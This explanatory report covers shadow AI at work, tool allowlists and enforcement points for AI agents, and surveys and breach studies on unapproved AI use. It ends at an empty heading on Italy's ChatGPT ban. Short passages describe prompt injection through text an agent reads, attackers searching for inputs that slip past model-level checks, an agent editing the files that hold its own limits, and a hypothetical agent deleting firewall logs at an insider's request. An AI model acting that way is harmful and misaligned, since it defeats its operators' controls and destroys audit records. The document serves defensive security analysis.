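# Shadow AI at work and the limits of tool allowlists for AI agents

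## What are shadow AI, AI agents and tool allowlists?

Shadow AI is the use of AI tools for work without the employer's approval or knowledge. At first this mostly meant employees pasting text into chatbots, but it now includes AI agents, software that uses a language model to choose actions repeatedly and tools to carry them out. Organisations respond in part with allowlists, which permit only what they name. An allowlist can cover the programs that staff may use or the tools that an agent may call, and an employer can have a thorough list of one kind and none of the other.

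### Shadow IT and shadow AI

Employees used unapproved technology long before language models, and security staff call this shadow IT. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) applies the term to assets that people use for business purposes without the organisation's knowledge. Its July 2023 guidance, *Shadow IT*, gives examples that include employees' own devices on the company network, company data in personal cloud storage, unapproved video-conferencing services and code in unmanaged repositories. People rarely do this out of malice. They find workarounds when they run out of storage, cannot share a file with a partner or wait too long for an answer to a request. The guidance distinguishes shadow IT from bring-your-own-device schemes, in which the employer keeps some control over company data on an employee's phone and can therefore manage the risk. An organisation cannot tell whether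 its shadow IT poses no risk or a critical one.

*NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, an Infosecurity Magazine report on an NCSC blog post of September 2026, describes shadow AI as a form of shadow IT so common that the agency advises organisations to reduce it but not to expect to eliminate it. Definitions vary slightly. Thomson Reuters refers to use without the knowledge or approval of the IT department, so a chatbot that a manager knows about still counts if no one has approved it. Approval also depends on how a product is used. If company files in a personal cloud account count as shadow IT, then company files in a personal account with an AI service presumably count too, even if the employer pays for a business version of the same service.

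Shadow AI differs from older shadow IT in two ways. Thomson Reuters points out that AI tools not only store or transmit data but also generate content, draw inferences and shape decisions, often with no record of how. The second difference is more recent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a first wave of conversational tools that ran in the browser, where network controls could observe them, and a second wave of agents that run on the employee's machine with the employee's privileges.

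### One turn of an agent's loop

Canale and Soulis define an agent as software that connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command line, a file system or a browser. This definition covers both commercial products and home-made scripts of a few dozen lines. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with cyber agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance adds that these systems are designed to operate without continuous human intervention, and that some can create other agents to handle parts of a task.

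For example, a coding assistant on a developer's laptop might be allowed to read a repository (the folder that holds a project's code and its history), run the project's tests, and install packages (ready-made software that other people publish). If the developer asks it to find out why a test fails, one turn of the loop goes as follows.

1. The assistant's software sends the model the developer's request, together with a description of each tool: its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes.
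2. The model produces text, part of which is a tool call. Here the call consists of the name of the test tool and, as its argument, the name of the failing test. So far nothing has happened outside the model.
3. The assistant's software reads the call, compares it with whatever rules apply, and runs the test.
4. The test's output, say an error message about a missing package, goes back to the model as further text, and the next turn begins. The model may now propose to install the package.

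The model only proposes actions, and ordinary software accesses the disk or the network on its behalf. A rule can therefore be applied to a proposed action before the software executes it.

The return path, from tools to the model, causes more trouble. Test output, web pages and documentation reach the model as text, just as the developer's request does. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone redirects the agent's actions by planting text in material it reads. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) argues that making the model ignore instructions from outside would be a poor remedy. An agent has to adjust its behaviour to what it reads, because that is how it learns to use a tool from the tool's documentation.

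Many agents get their tools from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The AI company Anthropic released this common standard as open source in November 2024. The application that contains the agent, called the host, opens a separate connection to each server and requests a list of its tools. To use a tool, the host sends a call to the server. In an example from the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification, the host sends the tool name "get_weather" and the location "New York", and the server returns the temperature and conditions as text. According to the protocol's architecture page, servers can be remote services or programs on the user's own machine, and the host must enforce security policy and obtain the user's consent. A local server runs with the permissions of the user's account.

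Two other details of the specification affect tool allowlists. A server's set of tools may change over time. Tool names also need to be unique only within one server, so two servers can each offer a tool called "search", and even the name a server gives itself may not be unique. A list of tool names alone is therefore ambiguous, and each entry has to identify the server by something more reliable than the name it gives itself.

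### Four lists with one name

"Allowlist" has largely replaced the older word "whitelist". The *whitelist* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers hosts, email addresses, network ports, running processes and applications that an organisation authorises on a system. In discussions of AI at work, "allowlist" refers to at least four different lists.

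| What the list names | What it restricts | Entry for the coding assistant | What the entry leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved applications | Staff | The assistant itself | Everything the assistant does once it runs |
| Permitted tools | The agent | "Install package" | Which package, unless a rule covers arguments too |
| Permitted commands | Programs the agent starts | The project's test program | What the test program does in turn |
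| Permitted network destinations | Connections from the agent's environment | A public package registry | What the agent fetches from there or sends to it |

Lists of applications are the oldest of these. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone) describes technology that uses such a list to control which programs may run on a computer, mainly to stop malware and unlicensed software. Many employers also use "tool allowlist" for an intranet page that names the approved AI services but isn't enforced by software. Even an enforced list of programs does not by itself stop anyone from opening a chatbot in an approved browser.

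The law firm Reed Smith summarises the five countries' agencies' advice on tools as keeping a registry of trusted third-party components and using nothing outside it. An MCP server can narrow the choice further by offering each caller only the tools it is authorised to use. If one of those tools is a command line, that single entry on the tool list gives the agent access to every program on the machine, so a second list, of commands, is needed to limit which programs it may start. Lists of destinations restrict connections by address and port, regardless of which tool opened them.

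A denylist, by contrast, permits everything except what it names. Truyo's *CM.L2-3.4.8*, a compliance vendor's copy of a security requirement for US defence contractors, calls the allowlist policy permit-by-exception and the denylist policy deny-by-exception, and rates the allowlist as the stronger way to restrict programs. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, gives the classic reason. If an allowlist omits something harmless, a user is refused and complains, so the mistake soon comes to light, but if a denylist omits something dangerous, the system allows it and people may never notice in normal use. This reasoning covers only omissions, and doesn't apply when someone deliberately adds an entry to an allowlist that permits more than they realised.

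### Least privilege and complete mediation

The same tutorial is the usual source for two other principles that people now apply to agents. In a 1974 article, Saltzer listed five design principles from his experience with Multics, an early multi-user computer system. *Security Design Principles* (2012) recounts how he and Schroeder expanded that article a year later. Their version has eight principles.

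Least privilege requires every program and user to work with only the privileges the job needs, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Complete mediation requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save time by remembering earlier results, because the authority may have changed since. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn of the same fault in agents, where an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision if the system checks permissions only at start-up and not at each call.

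Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a conventional program. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can request permissions to match, but an agent's task, and so the privileges it needs, can change with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent that a user tells to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing code. The agent needs to open that one page and write in one box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write anything. Similarly, the coding assistant only needs to read a piece of code to explain it, but a fixed list that has to serve every request will always include "install package".

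### Enforcement points

A rule also needs an enforcement point, a place where it is applied. The coding assistant has five possible enforcement points, which differ in how much the model's output can influence them.

The company can put the rule in the model's instructions, such as to install packages only from the company's own registry, but the rule then holds only when the model follows it. Christodorescu and colleagues stress that this guarantee is statistical and changes with the input. If a check refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can still search for the 1% that get through, and no one can prove that a language model will always apply a policy correctly.

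The agent's own software can enforce limits more reliably, because it handles each tool call after the model proposes it and before it runs. Ordinary code compares the tool's name and arguments with a list and refuses any call that does not match, however persuasive the surrounding text is. The software can also ask the user. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, and that the user see its arguments before the server receives them. However, Canale and Soulis found that several coding assistants keep their MCP configuration in files in the user's profile. If an agent has permission to change the files that hold its own limits, those limits depend on the model again.

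A proxy is a separate program that calls pass through on their way to a server. The 2026 version of MCP suits proxies. In the sample request in the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, the tool's name, "search", appears in a header, where a proxy can read it without opening the message, while the search term stays in the body. Servers can also mark some arguments to be copied into headers. A proxy has no effect on calls that bypass it, and the coding assistant may well run its tests directly on the laptop.

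The operating system can block a file from being opened or a program from starting, and it can apply the same restrictions to any programs that a permitted program starts. Sandboxes, which isolate a program from files, networks and credentials it does not need, rely partly on this ability. Finally, the network can block connections by destination. Network controls generally have little other information to use. Canale and Soulis note that these controls detect an encrypted connection but not which process opened it, and that they miss laptops outside the corporate network.

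The model's output determines which requests reach a control at the proxy, operating system or network, but not how the control answers them, provided that the agent has no rights to reconfigure it. Controls that are independent in this way have less information about what an action means. An operating system registers that a program wrote a file, but not whether the developer wanted it to. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a dilemma for agents that operate a screen, where rules about clicks and keystrokes are brittle, while rules about the user's purpose may not correspond to anything concrete that a control can check. One system they discuss applies rules to the messages between browser and website, where a rule can be both meaningful and enforceable.

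### Calls and effects

Any tool allowlist, wherever an organisation enforces it, limits which calls an agent makes. But the organisation cares about the effects of those calls, such as whether customer data leaves the company or someone else's code runs on a developer's laptop. The agencies' guidance gives the example of a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to do so. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, and its permissions allow every step.

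The coding assistant has the same gap, even without a malicious insider. Its list has no entry for writing files, contacting outside servers or running a stranger's program. But installing a package writes files and usually contacts a registry, and many package managers also run set-up code written by the package's publisher. The "run tests" permission lets the assistant run whatever code the project's tests contain. The assistant's reach, meaning everything it can affect directly or through the services it may contact, is therefore much larger than its three permissions suggest.

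The gap between permitting a call and permitting its effects depends on the tool. A weather lookup does little beyond what its name implies, so the two decisions are nearly the same. For a command line, they are almost unrelated. Agent use has been shifting towards tools with larger consequences. In an analysis of 177,436 agent tools that Canale and Soulis cite, "action" tools, which change something outside the agent, rose from 27% to 65% of usage. Rules on a tool's arguments can narrow the gap, for example by permitting only specific versions of specific packages, but someone then has to examine what those packages do when they run.

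## How many employees use AI tools their employer has not approved?

Estimates range from about a fifth to two-thirds of employees. Companies that sell security or workplace software paid for most of the studies. Some studies count employees who use unapproved tools, some count those who believed they were breaking a rule, and some count those who signed in with a personal account. The results that best match the definition of shadow AI put its use at between a fifth and a half of employees in large organisations.

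### What the surveys asked

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports an online survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG funded the work, and the university's researchers ran it independently. They matched each national sample to official statistics on age, gender and region. Only 32,352 of the respondents had jobs, and 23% of those were self-employed or owned a business, so they did not need an employer's approval to use AI tools.

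KPMG's *Shadow AI is already here* (2025) reports that 44% of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies. Over half avoided revealing when they had used AI and presented its output as their own work, and three in five had seen or heard of colleagues using AI inappropriately. The 44% may include people who used only approved tools, since pasting customer records into an approved chatbot can also break a policy. KPMG, which sells AI governance services, still treats the figure as a measure of shadow AI. The survey also found that only 41% of employees had an employer with a policy on generative AI. Unless the two questions went to different groups, some of the 44% must have broken other rules, such as older ones on confidential data.

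The computer maker Lenovo surveyed 6,000 full-time employees in 12 countries in December 2025 and January 2026, all at organisations with at least 1,000 workers. According to HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*, between one-fifth and one-third of them used AI without oversight from their IT teams. HCAMag does not explain why the result is a range. Some of this use may have been approved, since a head of marketing, for example, could have bought a chatbot for the whole department without telling IT. Among the AI users surveyed, 22% said their employer provided no AI tools, so they must have got their tools elsewhere, though some of their employers may have allowed public ones.

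BlackFog, which sells software to prevent data theft, asked more directly about approval. It surveyed 2,000 employees in the UK and the US, at companies with more than 500 staff, and 49% said they used AI tools at work that their employer had not approved. IT Brief's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) also reports that 34% of all respondents used free versions of tools that their company had approved. If approval covers only the paid version, these people were using shadow AI too, and the total would be between 49% and 83%, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

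The highest figure comes from *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026), which reports that 66% of surveyed office professionals had used AI tools at work despite believing that company policy did not permit it. This includes anyone who had done so even once, however long ago. PagerDuty, whose software helps companies manage IT failures, commissioned Wakefield Research to survey 1,250 office professionals in Australia, Japan, the UK and the US between 9 and 20 April 2026. All of them worked outside IT, at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million.

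Janke describes the 66% in one place as a share of all office professionals and in another as a share of those who have used AI. If nine in ten respondents had used AI, the second reading would lower the share of the whole sample to about 59%. Some respondents also seem to have read the questions loosely. Of those who had used AI outside company policy, 48% reported formal consequences such as a warning or disciplinary action. Combined with the 66%, that would mean these companies have formally warned or disciplined nearly a third of their office staff over AI, which is hard to believe.

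Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, interviewed 32 executives and managers between December 2025 and April 2026 for *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026). The participants worked at 27 Australian organisations that run communications, energy or water services. Participants at 26 of the organisations reported shadow AI. The participant at the remaining one knew of none and credited an early block on all unapproved AI tools. One manager guessed that "close to 80 or 90% of people" used it. Interviews cannot give a percentage of employees, but these show that shadow AI is common even in tightly regulated industries, and that its users include managers and administrators with elevated permissions. One participant admitted to having used it to prepare a technical report.

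### What monitoring software records

The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (Hylender, Langlois and colleagues, 2026) classifies 45% of employees as regular users of AI on their corporate devices, up from 15% a year earlier. A regular user is anyone who accesses an AI platform at least once every 15 days, whether or not the employer has authorised it. Verizon, a telecommunications company that also sells security services, publishes the report annually and collects the records on AI use from other firms. These records come from security software on work devices, which can record which AI services people open and which accounts they use.

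Some coverage described approved AI use as shadow AI. Verdict, a business technology site, reported that the percentage of employees "using shadow AI" had risen from 15% to 45%, but the 45% includes everyone who regularly uses an AI service that their employer has bought and approved.

Verizon's evidence on shadow AI is a separate figure: 67% of users reached AI services from their corporate devices through non-corporate accounts, down from 72% the year before. If these are the same regular users, the share of all employees is

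0.67 × 0.45 ≈ 0.30, or about 30%.

The same calculation for the year before gives 0.72 × 0.15, or about 11%. On these numbers, the share of employees regularly using AI through personal accounts nearly tripled in a year. The whole increase came from growth in AI use, since personal accounts became slightly less common among AI users.

The 30% assumes that the 67% refers to regular users only, which Hylender and colleagues do not state. If it covers everyone who used AI at all, a larger group, then more than 30% of employees had used a non-corporate account. If the 45% and the 67% came from different sets of companies, multiplying them mixes two populations. The growth from 15% to 45% also needs some caution, since Hylender and colleagues acknowledge that the firms supplying their data change from year to year.

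They also include a figure close to a direct count of unapproved tools. At the average company, more than 15% of users had installed unauthorised AI extensions in their browsers. These extensions often collect what the user is reading, including pages on the company's internal sites. The 15% is a minimum for shadow AI in the browser, because most people who use an unapproved chatbot open its website without installing an extension.

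Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* draws on records from LayerX, a browser-security company that Akamai recently acquired. LayerX is also one of Verizon's many data suppliers, so the two reports are not fully independent. In the LayerX records, 47% of AI conversations took place under personal identities. Of the conversations under corporate email addresses, 14.4% ran on personal subscriptions, or nearly 8% of all conversations. In total, about 55% of conversations took place outside the accounts that employers manage.

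These are shares of conversations, and the share of employees could be quite different. Half of the users had 12 conversations or fewer, while the most active 5% had at least 144 each, so the accounts of a few heavy users strongly affect the total. The share also varies by product, with more than 60% of ChatGPT conversations under personal identities, compared with less than 10% for the version of Microsoft's Copilot that comes with its business software. Akamai also found that each of the four most popular AI applications reached more than 20% of an organisation's users on average, while the many applications ranked tenth or lower each reached less than 5%. An employer that checks only the famous chatbots would miss these smaller applications, although few people use any one of them.

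### Why the figures differ

Suppose an accountant's employer pays for the business version of a chatbot. If she uses it through her company account, she counts only as an AI user. If she signs in to the free version with her private email address, monitoring software will record a personal account, but she may truthfully say in a survey that she uses only approved tools. If she uses a translation service that nobody at the company has reviewed, she is using an unapproved tool. She knowingly breaks a rule only if the company has one and she has heard of it.

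Each study therefore counts some people who are not using shadow AI and leaves out some who are.

| What the study counted | Result | Counted, but not shadow AI | Shadow AI left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI against policy (Gillespie and colleagues) | 44% of employees | Approved tools used with forbidden data | Unapproved use where there is no policy |
| Use outside IT oversight (Lenovo, in HCAMag) | 20–33% of employees | Tools that another department properly approved | Tools that IT can see but has not approved |
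| Use of unapproved tools (BlackFog, in IT Brief) | 49% of employees | Approved tools that employees wrongly think are unapproved | Free versions of approved products |
| Use believed to be forbidden (PagerDuty, in Janke) | 66% of office staff or of AI users | Use that the policy in fact allowed | Unapproved use that employees thought was allowed |
| Non-corporate accounts (Verizon, in Hylender and colleagues) | About 30% of employees, by calculation | Private use, and personal accounts that the employer accepts | Unapproved tools under a company address |
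| Personal identities (Akamai) | 47% of conversations | Private use on a work computer | Use on personal devices |

The samples also differ, and so do their estimates of how many people use AI at work every week, approved or not. The share was 86% in BlackFog's survey, about 70% in Lenovo's and almost a third in the Melbourne study, while LayerX recorded 18%. Part of the gap is due to timing, since the Melbourne study collected its answers about a year before Lenovo did. It also included small firms, manual workers and the self-employed, whereas BlackFog and Lenovo surveyed only larger organisations. Since estimates of ordinary AI use can differ by a factor of more than four, a gap between two estimates of shadow AI does not necessarily mean that one group of employees is more likely to break the rules.

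Even the two sets of monitoring records give different figures. LayerX found that 18% of users wrote a prompt in a given week and 30% in a given month, so its 15-day figure would fall between the two. Verizon's 15-day figure is 45%. The most likely reason for the gap is that LayerX counts people who write prompts, while Verizon counts people who access an AI platform, which may include some who open the page and type nothing.

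### What employees report and what devices record

Surveys can cover every device a person uses, including a private phone, and can ask whether the employer had given permission. But their results depend on what people know and are willing to admit. In the PagerDuty survey, 29% of those who use AI for work were unsure whether their use was permitted. Employees who have never read the policy may not know they are breaking it, and others may deny it for fear of discipline, even in an anonymous questionnaire. Surveys may also overstate use, because people who answer them online are probably more comfortable with new technology than their colleagues. Employees may also use AI without realising it when a supplier adds an AI feature to software the company has already approved. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues treat these features as a separate risk, because the company did not assess them when it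 approved the software.

Monitoring software does not rely on employees' memory or honesty, and it can also record what kind of data they send. But it records nothing on a private phone or a home computer, and several of the managers whom Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed said they could not see what staff were doing when they worked remotely or used personal devices. Browser records also miss AI agents that run as separate programs on an employee's machine. The companies in the data are customers of security firms, so they may not be representative of employers in general.

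The records also cannot measure shadow AI on their own, because they do not show whether an employee used a tool for work or whether the employer had approved it. Someone using a personal account on a work laptop could be drafting a client contract or looking for a recipe. Approval depends on the employer's own list, which may be out of date or may not exist. To get a reliable number for its own staff, a company would have to compare device records with its list of approved tools and then ask employees, without threat of punishment, about everything the records cannot cover.

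Despite these weaknesses, Lenovo's one-fifth to one-third, the 30% implied by Verizon's figures, and BlackFog's 49% are fairly close, even though they rest on different methods or different questions. All three mainly cover large or well-equipped organisations. PagerDuty's 66% is less useful as an estimate of current use because it counts anyone who has ever used AI in a way they believed broke company policy.

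### Leaks through AI tools

The best-known case is Samsung's. In March 2023 its semiconductor division began letting engineers use ChatGPT, and Korean newspapers soon reported three leaks within about three weeks. Engineers had twice pasted in source code, once to fix an error and once to improve the code, and an employee had submitted a record of an internal meeting to produce minutes. Samsung first limited the length of prompts, then in May banned generative AI tools on company devices. The division had permitted ChatGPT, and the fault lay in what employees entered into it, though people often cite the case as an example of shadow AI. No competitor is publicly known to have obtained the code.

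A similar case came to light in early 2026. According to Akamai, a US government official put internal documents from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which advises other American agencies on security, into a public AI service while trying to complete a routine analysis. The documents were sensitive but not classified, and no attacker was involved.

Many companies run data loss prevention software, which checks what leaves their devices and flags transfers that break policy. Hylender and colleagues report that shadow AI was the third most common non-malicious insider action in data from such software in 2025, and that its share had grown fourfold in a year. They examined about 858,000 flagged events involving generative AI tools. As at Samsung, the uploaded material was most often source code, followed by images and structured data. Research and technical documents appeared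 in 3.2% of events.

Employees report sharing sensitive material too. In the PagerDuty survey, 34% had entered customer data into public AI tools and 31% had entered financial information. In BlackFog's survey, 23% had shared financial statements or sales data through unapproved tools.

These counts do not measure breaches. Verizon's researchers call an incident a breach only when someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party, and they classify potential exposure separately. When an engineer pastes code into a chatbot, the provider receives it and may store it or use it for training, depending on the account's terms. The employer has lost control of the code, but in most cases nobody finds out whether any harm followed. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues observed no major incident at the 27 organisations they studied, and they worry mainly that these organisations could not reconstruct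 what had happened if one occurred.

### IBM's breach studies

The claim that shadow AI causes expensive breaches rests largely on IBM's annual study. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts the interviews, and IBM, which sells security products, sponsors the study and analyses and publishes the results. For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, Ponemon interviewed 3,470 people at 600 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Of these organisations, 20% said they had suffered a breach due to security incidents involving shadow AI. FM magazine's *Shadow AI emerges as significant cybersecurity threat* reported this as 20% of data breaches globally, which the sample cannot support.

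In the 2026 study, which covers 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026, the figure rose to 43%. Not all accounts say what this is a percentage of. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) calls it the share of security incidents that involved shadow AI. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) says only that such incidents "more than doubled to 43 percent", and Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) gives no base either. IBM's own press release (2026) does not mention the figure.

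The 43% is probably a share of breached organisations, as IBM clearly states the 20% was in 2025. All three accounts compare the two figures, and the comparison would be invalid if the base had changed from organisations to incidents. If the base is breached organisations, about 259 of 602 reported a breach involving shadow AI, compared with 120 of 600 the year before. Until the base is confirmed, it is unsafe to quote the result as either "43% of breaches" or "43% of companies".

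The increase is hard to interpret. Ponemon draws a new sample of companies each year. Emerging Europe points out that the sample is non-statistical, so margins of error do not apply, and that Ponemon did not test whether the organisations that declined to take part differed from the rest. Shadow AI may have contributed to more breaches in 2026, or investigators may have become more likely to look for it after a year in which security firms and the press often wrote about it.

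A larger problem is that every organisation in the study had a breach, so IBM's data cannot be used to estimate the risk of a breach through shadow AI. Suppose employees use shadow AI at 1,000 companies, and 10 of them suffer a breach through it in a given year. A study of breached companies can include those 10 but none of the other 990. If it also includes 13 companies that attackers breached in some other way, shadow AI will account for 10 of 23 cases, or 43%, even though only 1% of the companies with shadow AI had such a breach. With other numbers, the same 43% could go with a much higher risk. For the same reason, the data cannot support the claim in IBM's press release for the earlier study (IBM, 2025) that ungoverned systems are "more likely to be breached". An appendix to Verizon's report warns against making this mistake with its own figures, noting that ransomware was present in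 48% of breaches but that this does not mean a company has a 48% chance of an attack.

The cost figure that commentators quote most often is $670,000, the difference in 2025 between the average cost of a breach at organisations with high levels of shadow AI and at those with low levels or none. The difference is smaller when breaches involving shadow AI are compared with all breaches. It was $190,000 in 2025 ($4.63 million against $4.44 million) and $400,000 in 2026 ($5.39 million against $4.99 million). Ponemon extrapolated these estimates from interviews rather than taking the costs from company accounts.

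IBM's 2025 report describes shadow AI as "driving up breach costs", but, as Emerging Europe notes, the study measures each cost factor in isolation and does not establish causation. Other features of the same companies could explain the higher costs. In the shadow AI incidents, the compromised data was most often spread across several environments, such as public clouds and the company's own servers. Among all breaches, with or without AI, those of data stored this way cost an average of $5.05 million in 2025, compared with $4.01 million for data held only on a company's own premises. A company with scattered data and poor records of its own systems may well have both more shadow AI and more expensive breaches.

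Verizon's breach data suggest a smaller role for employees. Of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, Hylender and colleagues attribute just under 4% to insiders who misused their access, including people who broke data rules for convenience. Employees' mistakes, such as sending data to the wrong recipient, account for nearly 9% more. These shares make it unlikely that employees' use of unapproved AI directly causes close to 43% of all breaches. They do not refute IBM's 43%, however, because a breach that began with shadow AI could fall under another heading, for example if attackers broke into the AI provider.

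## Why do policies and blocks not stop them?

Employees may use an unapproved AI tool because they don't know the rule, because their employer offers no tool for the job, because the approved tool is worse, or because they think the gain is worth the risk. Each reason calls for a different response. A clear notice might stop someone who doesn't know the rule, but not someone who has read it and decided to ignore it. Surveys offer evidence for all four reasons, but they don't show what share of shadow AI each accounts for, and many people probably have more than one.

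### Rules that employees do not know

In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of one software organisation, 41 of 65 respondents were not aware of any AI policy. Another 18 knew of one but were unclear on the details, and only 6 said they knew the policy and followed it. The study did not establish whether the organisation had a policy, so there may not have been one to know about.

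A larger survey comes from WalkMe, an SAP subsidiary that sells software to guide employees through workplace applications. For WalkMe's *The State of Digital Adoption 2026* (2026), an agency surveyed 2,050 office and hybrid workers and 1,700 senior leaders early in 2026, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Only 21% of the workers had ever been warned about AI policies. *White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 34% of them did not know which tools their employer had approved. Of the leaders, 78% saw a need to discipline employees for shadow AI.

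Ignorance cannot be the whole explanation, however. In the same survey, 45% of workers had used an unapproved tool in the past 30 days. If 34% did not know which tools were approved, then at least 11% of all workers knew and used an unapproved one anyway. Most respondents to the PagerDuty survey had also at some time used AI in a way they believed was forbidden, and Janke reports that 86% of them thought their company had a formal AI policy. The two surveys differ on enforcement. PagerDuty's figures imply that nearly a third of office staff faced formal consequences, but only a fifth of workers in WalkMe's survey recalled a warning of any kind.

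Some managers contradict company policy by supporting employees' use of unapproved AI tools. In a survey covered by Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*, 57% of those using unapproved tools said their direct manager knew about it and supported it. Only 10% of all the employees surveyed said their company strictly prohibited shadow AI, while 16% said their company actively encouraged it. An employee could easily mistake a manager's support for the employer's approval.

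### Missing or inferior tools

Some employers have not approved any AI tool. Lichtenberg cites a 2025 MIT study in which employees at more than 90% of companies used personal chatbot accounts for work, while only 40% of the companies had an official subscription. So at least half of the companies had employees using personal accounts but no official subscription. At least 30% had both, so a subscription did not end the use of personal accounts. A company may count toward the 90% even if few of its employees use personal accounts.

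In a survey by the data-security vendor BlackFog (2026), 63% of respondents thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if their company provided no approved option. Training is often missing too. In the Lenovo survey covered by Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*, 31% of users got no training from their employer, and half of the employees said better training would help them get more value from AI.

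An approved tool may be slower or less suitable than the one an employee uses at home. Canadian HR Reporter's *Why do employees keep turning to shadow AI?* (2026) reports on a 2026 survey of workers by Ricoh, which sells office equipment and services. In the survey, 45% said they used unapproved AI tools at least monthly to get work done quickly, and 53% (presumably of those who use unapproved tools) said they did so because approved tools create extra work and friction. Emmanuelle Vaast, dean of management at McGill University, told the magazine that IT departments usually approve new tools with security in mind and cannot always anticipate what employees need.

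Leaders may not realise that employees find their tools inadequate. In WalkMe's survey, 88% of leaders believed employees had adequate tools, but only 21% of employees fully agreed. The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the 21% excludes employees who agreed with reservations. WalkMe also has a commercial interest in showing that people struggle with their software. Poor approved tools do not always lead to shadow AI, since 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the past 30 days and done the work by hand.

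Habit may matter as much as quality. Janke reports that 89% of those who use AI for their jobs first adopted it outside work. IBM's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?* describes a survey of American office workers that the company sponsored. In it, 35% of employees aged 18 to 24 said they were likely to use only personal AI applications instead of approved ones, compared with 14% of older employees. Habit could also explain why a third of BlackFog's respondents used the free versions of products their company had approved.

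Better tools would plausibly reduce shadow AI, but the evidence is mostly employees' predictions about their own behaviour. In ManageEngine's *The Shadow AI Surge*, a survey from a company that sells IT management software, 63% said official tools relevant to their tasks would make them more likely to follow the policy, and 66% said the same of clear policies that are fair and practical. These answers may overstate how many would switch, because people who want to keep their favourite chatbot have a reason to blame the official tools.

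### Speed before security

Other employees know the rule and accept the risk. In BlackFog's survey, 60% agreed that unapproved tools are worth the security risk if they help people work faster or meet deadlines, and 21% thought their employer would overlook their use as long as the work was done on time. The employee benefits from faster work immediately, while a leak would mostly harm the company or its customers.

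Senior staff are the most willing to take this risk. BlackFog found that 69% of presidents and C-level executives and 66% of directors and senior vice-presidents put speed before privacy or security, compared with 37% of administrative staff and 38% of junior executives. *The Shadow AI Behavior Report* (2026) from Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software, gives the same percentages for top executives, directors and administrative staff. The report combines Teramind's own research with other companies' data, so its table probably repeats BlackFog's result rather than confirming it with a second survey.

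A separate survey by TrustedTech, an IT services company, measured behaviour as well as attitudes. It found that 65% of decision-makers used shadow AI, compared with 31% of other employees, according to Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI*. Decision-makers were also more likely to believe that their organisation monitors AI use, and some may avoid approved tools because they do not want a record under their name. It is less clear what "unapproved" means for someone who can approve tools, but the results do not fit the idea that shadow AI is a habit of careless junior staff.

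In the PagerDuty survey, 81% of employees believed their company applied its AI rules differently to leaders. Many leaders are also ambivalent about the rules. Most of the leaders WalkMe surveyed wanted discipline, but 62% thought people overstated the risk of shadow AI compared with the risk of using AI too little.

### What employees do when a tool is banned

Teramind reports that 45% of employees find workarounds when their employer blocks an application, and that 48% would keep using AI tools despite an explicit ban. It concludes that blocking redirects shadow AI without stopping it. Teramind calls its findings "directional". According to IT Brief New Zealand, its own survey was of 300 chief information security officers, so it is unclear which employees gave these answers. In TrustedTech's survey, nearly a third of employees said they would continue despite a ban and possible disciplinary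 action. The mention of discipline may explain the lower figure. In both cases, more than half of employees did not say they would defy a ban.

*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) is an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals. Eight of them worked for companies that banned generative AI, and five of those eight admitted using it secretly. Three participants used it on a personal laptop instead of a company device. Some feared that without AI they would work more slowly and put their jobs at risk, so the same ban might hold better among colleagues without that fear.

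None of these surveys and interviews followed the same workforce before and after a block or the introduction of an approved tool, so their workplace evidence is correlational at best. If a company that bans AI has a lot of covert use, the ban may have pushed people into secrecy, or the company may have imposed it because so many people were already using AI. Among the 27 Australian organisations in the CSIRO interviews, the only one with no known shadow AI had blocked unapproved tools early. The block may have worked, or it may have moved AI use to places where managers could not see it.

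### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

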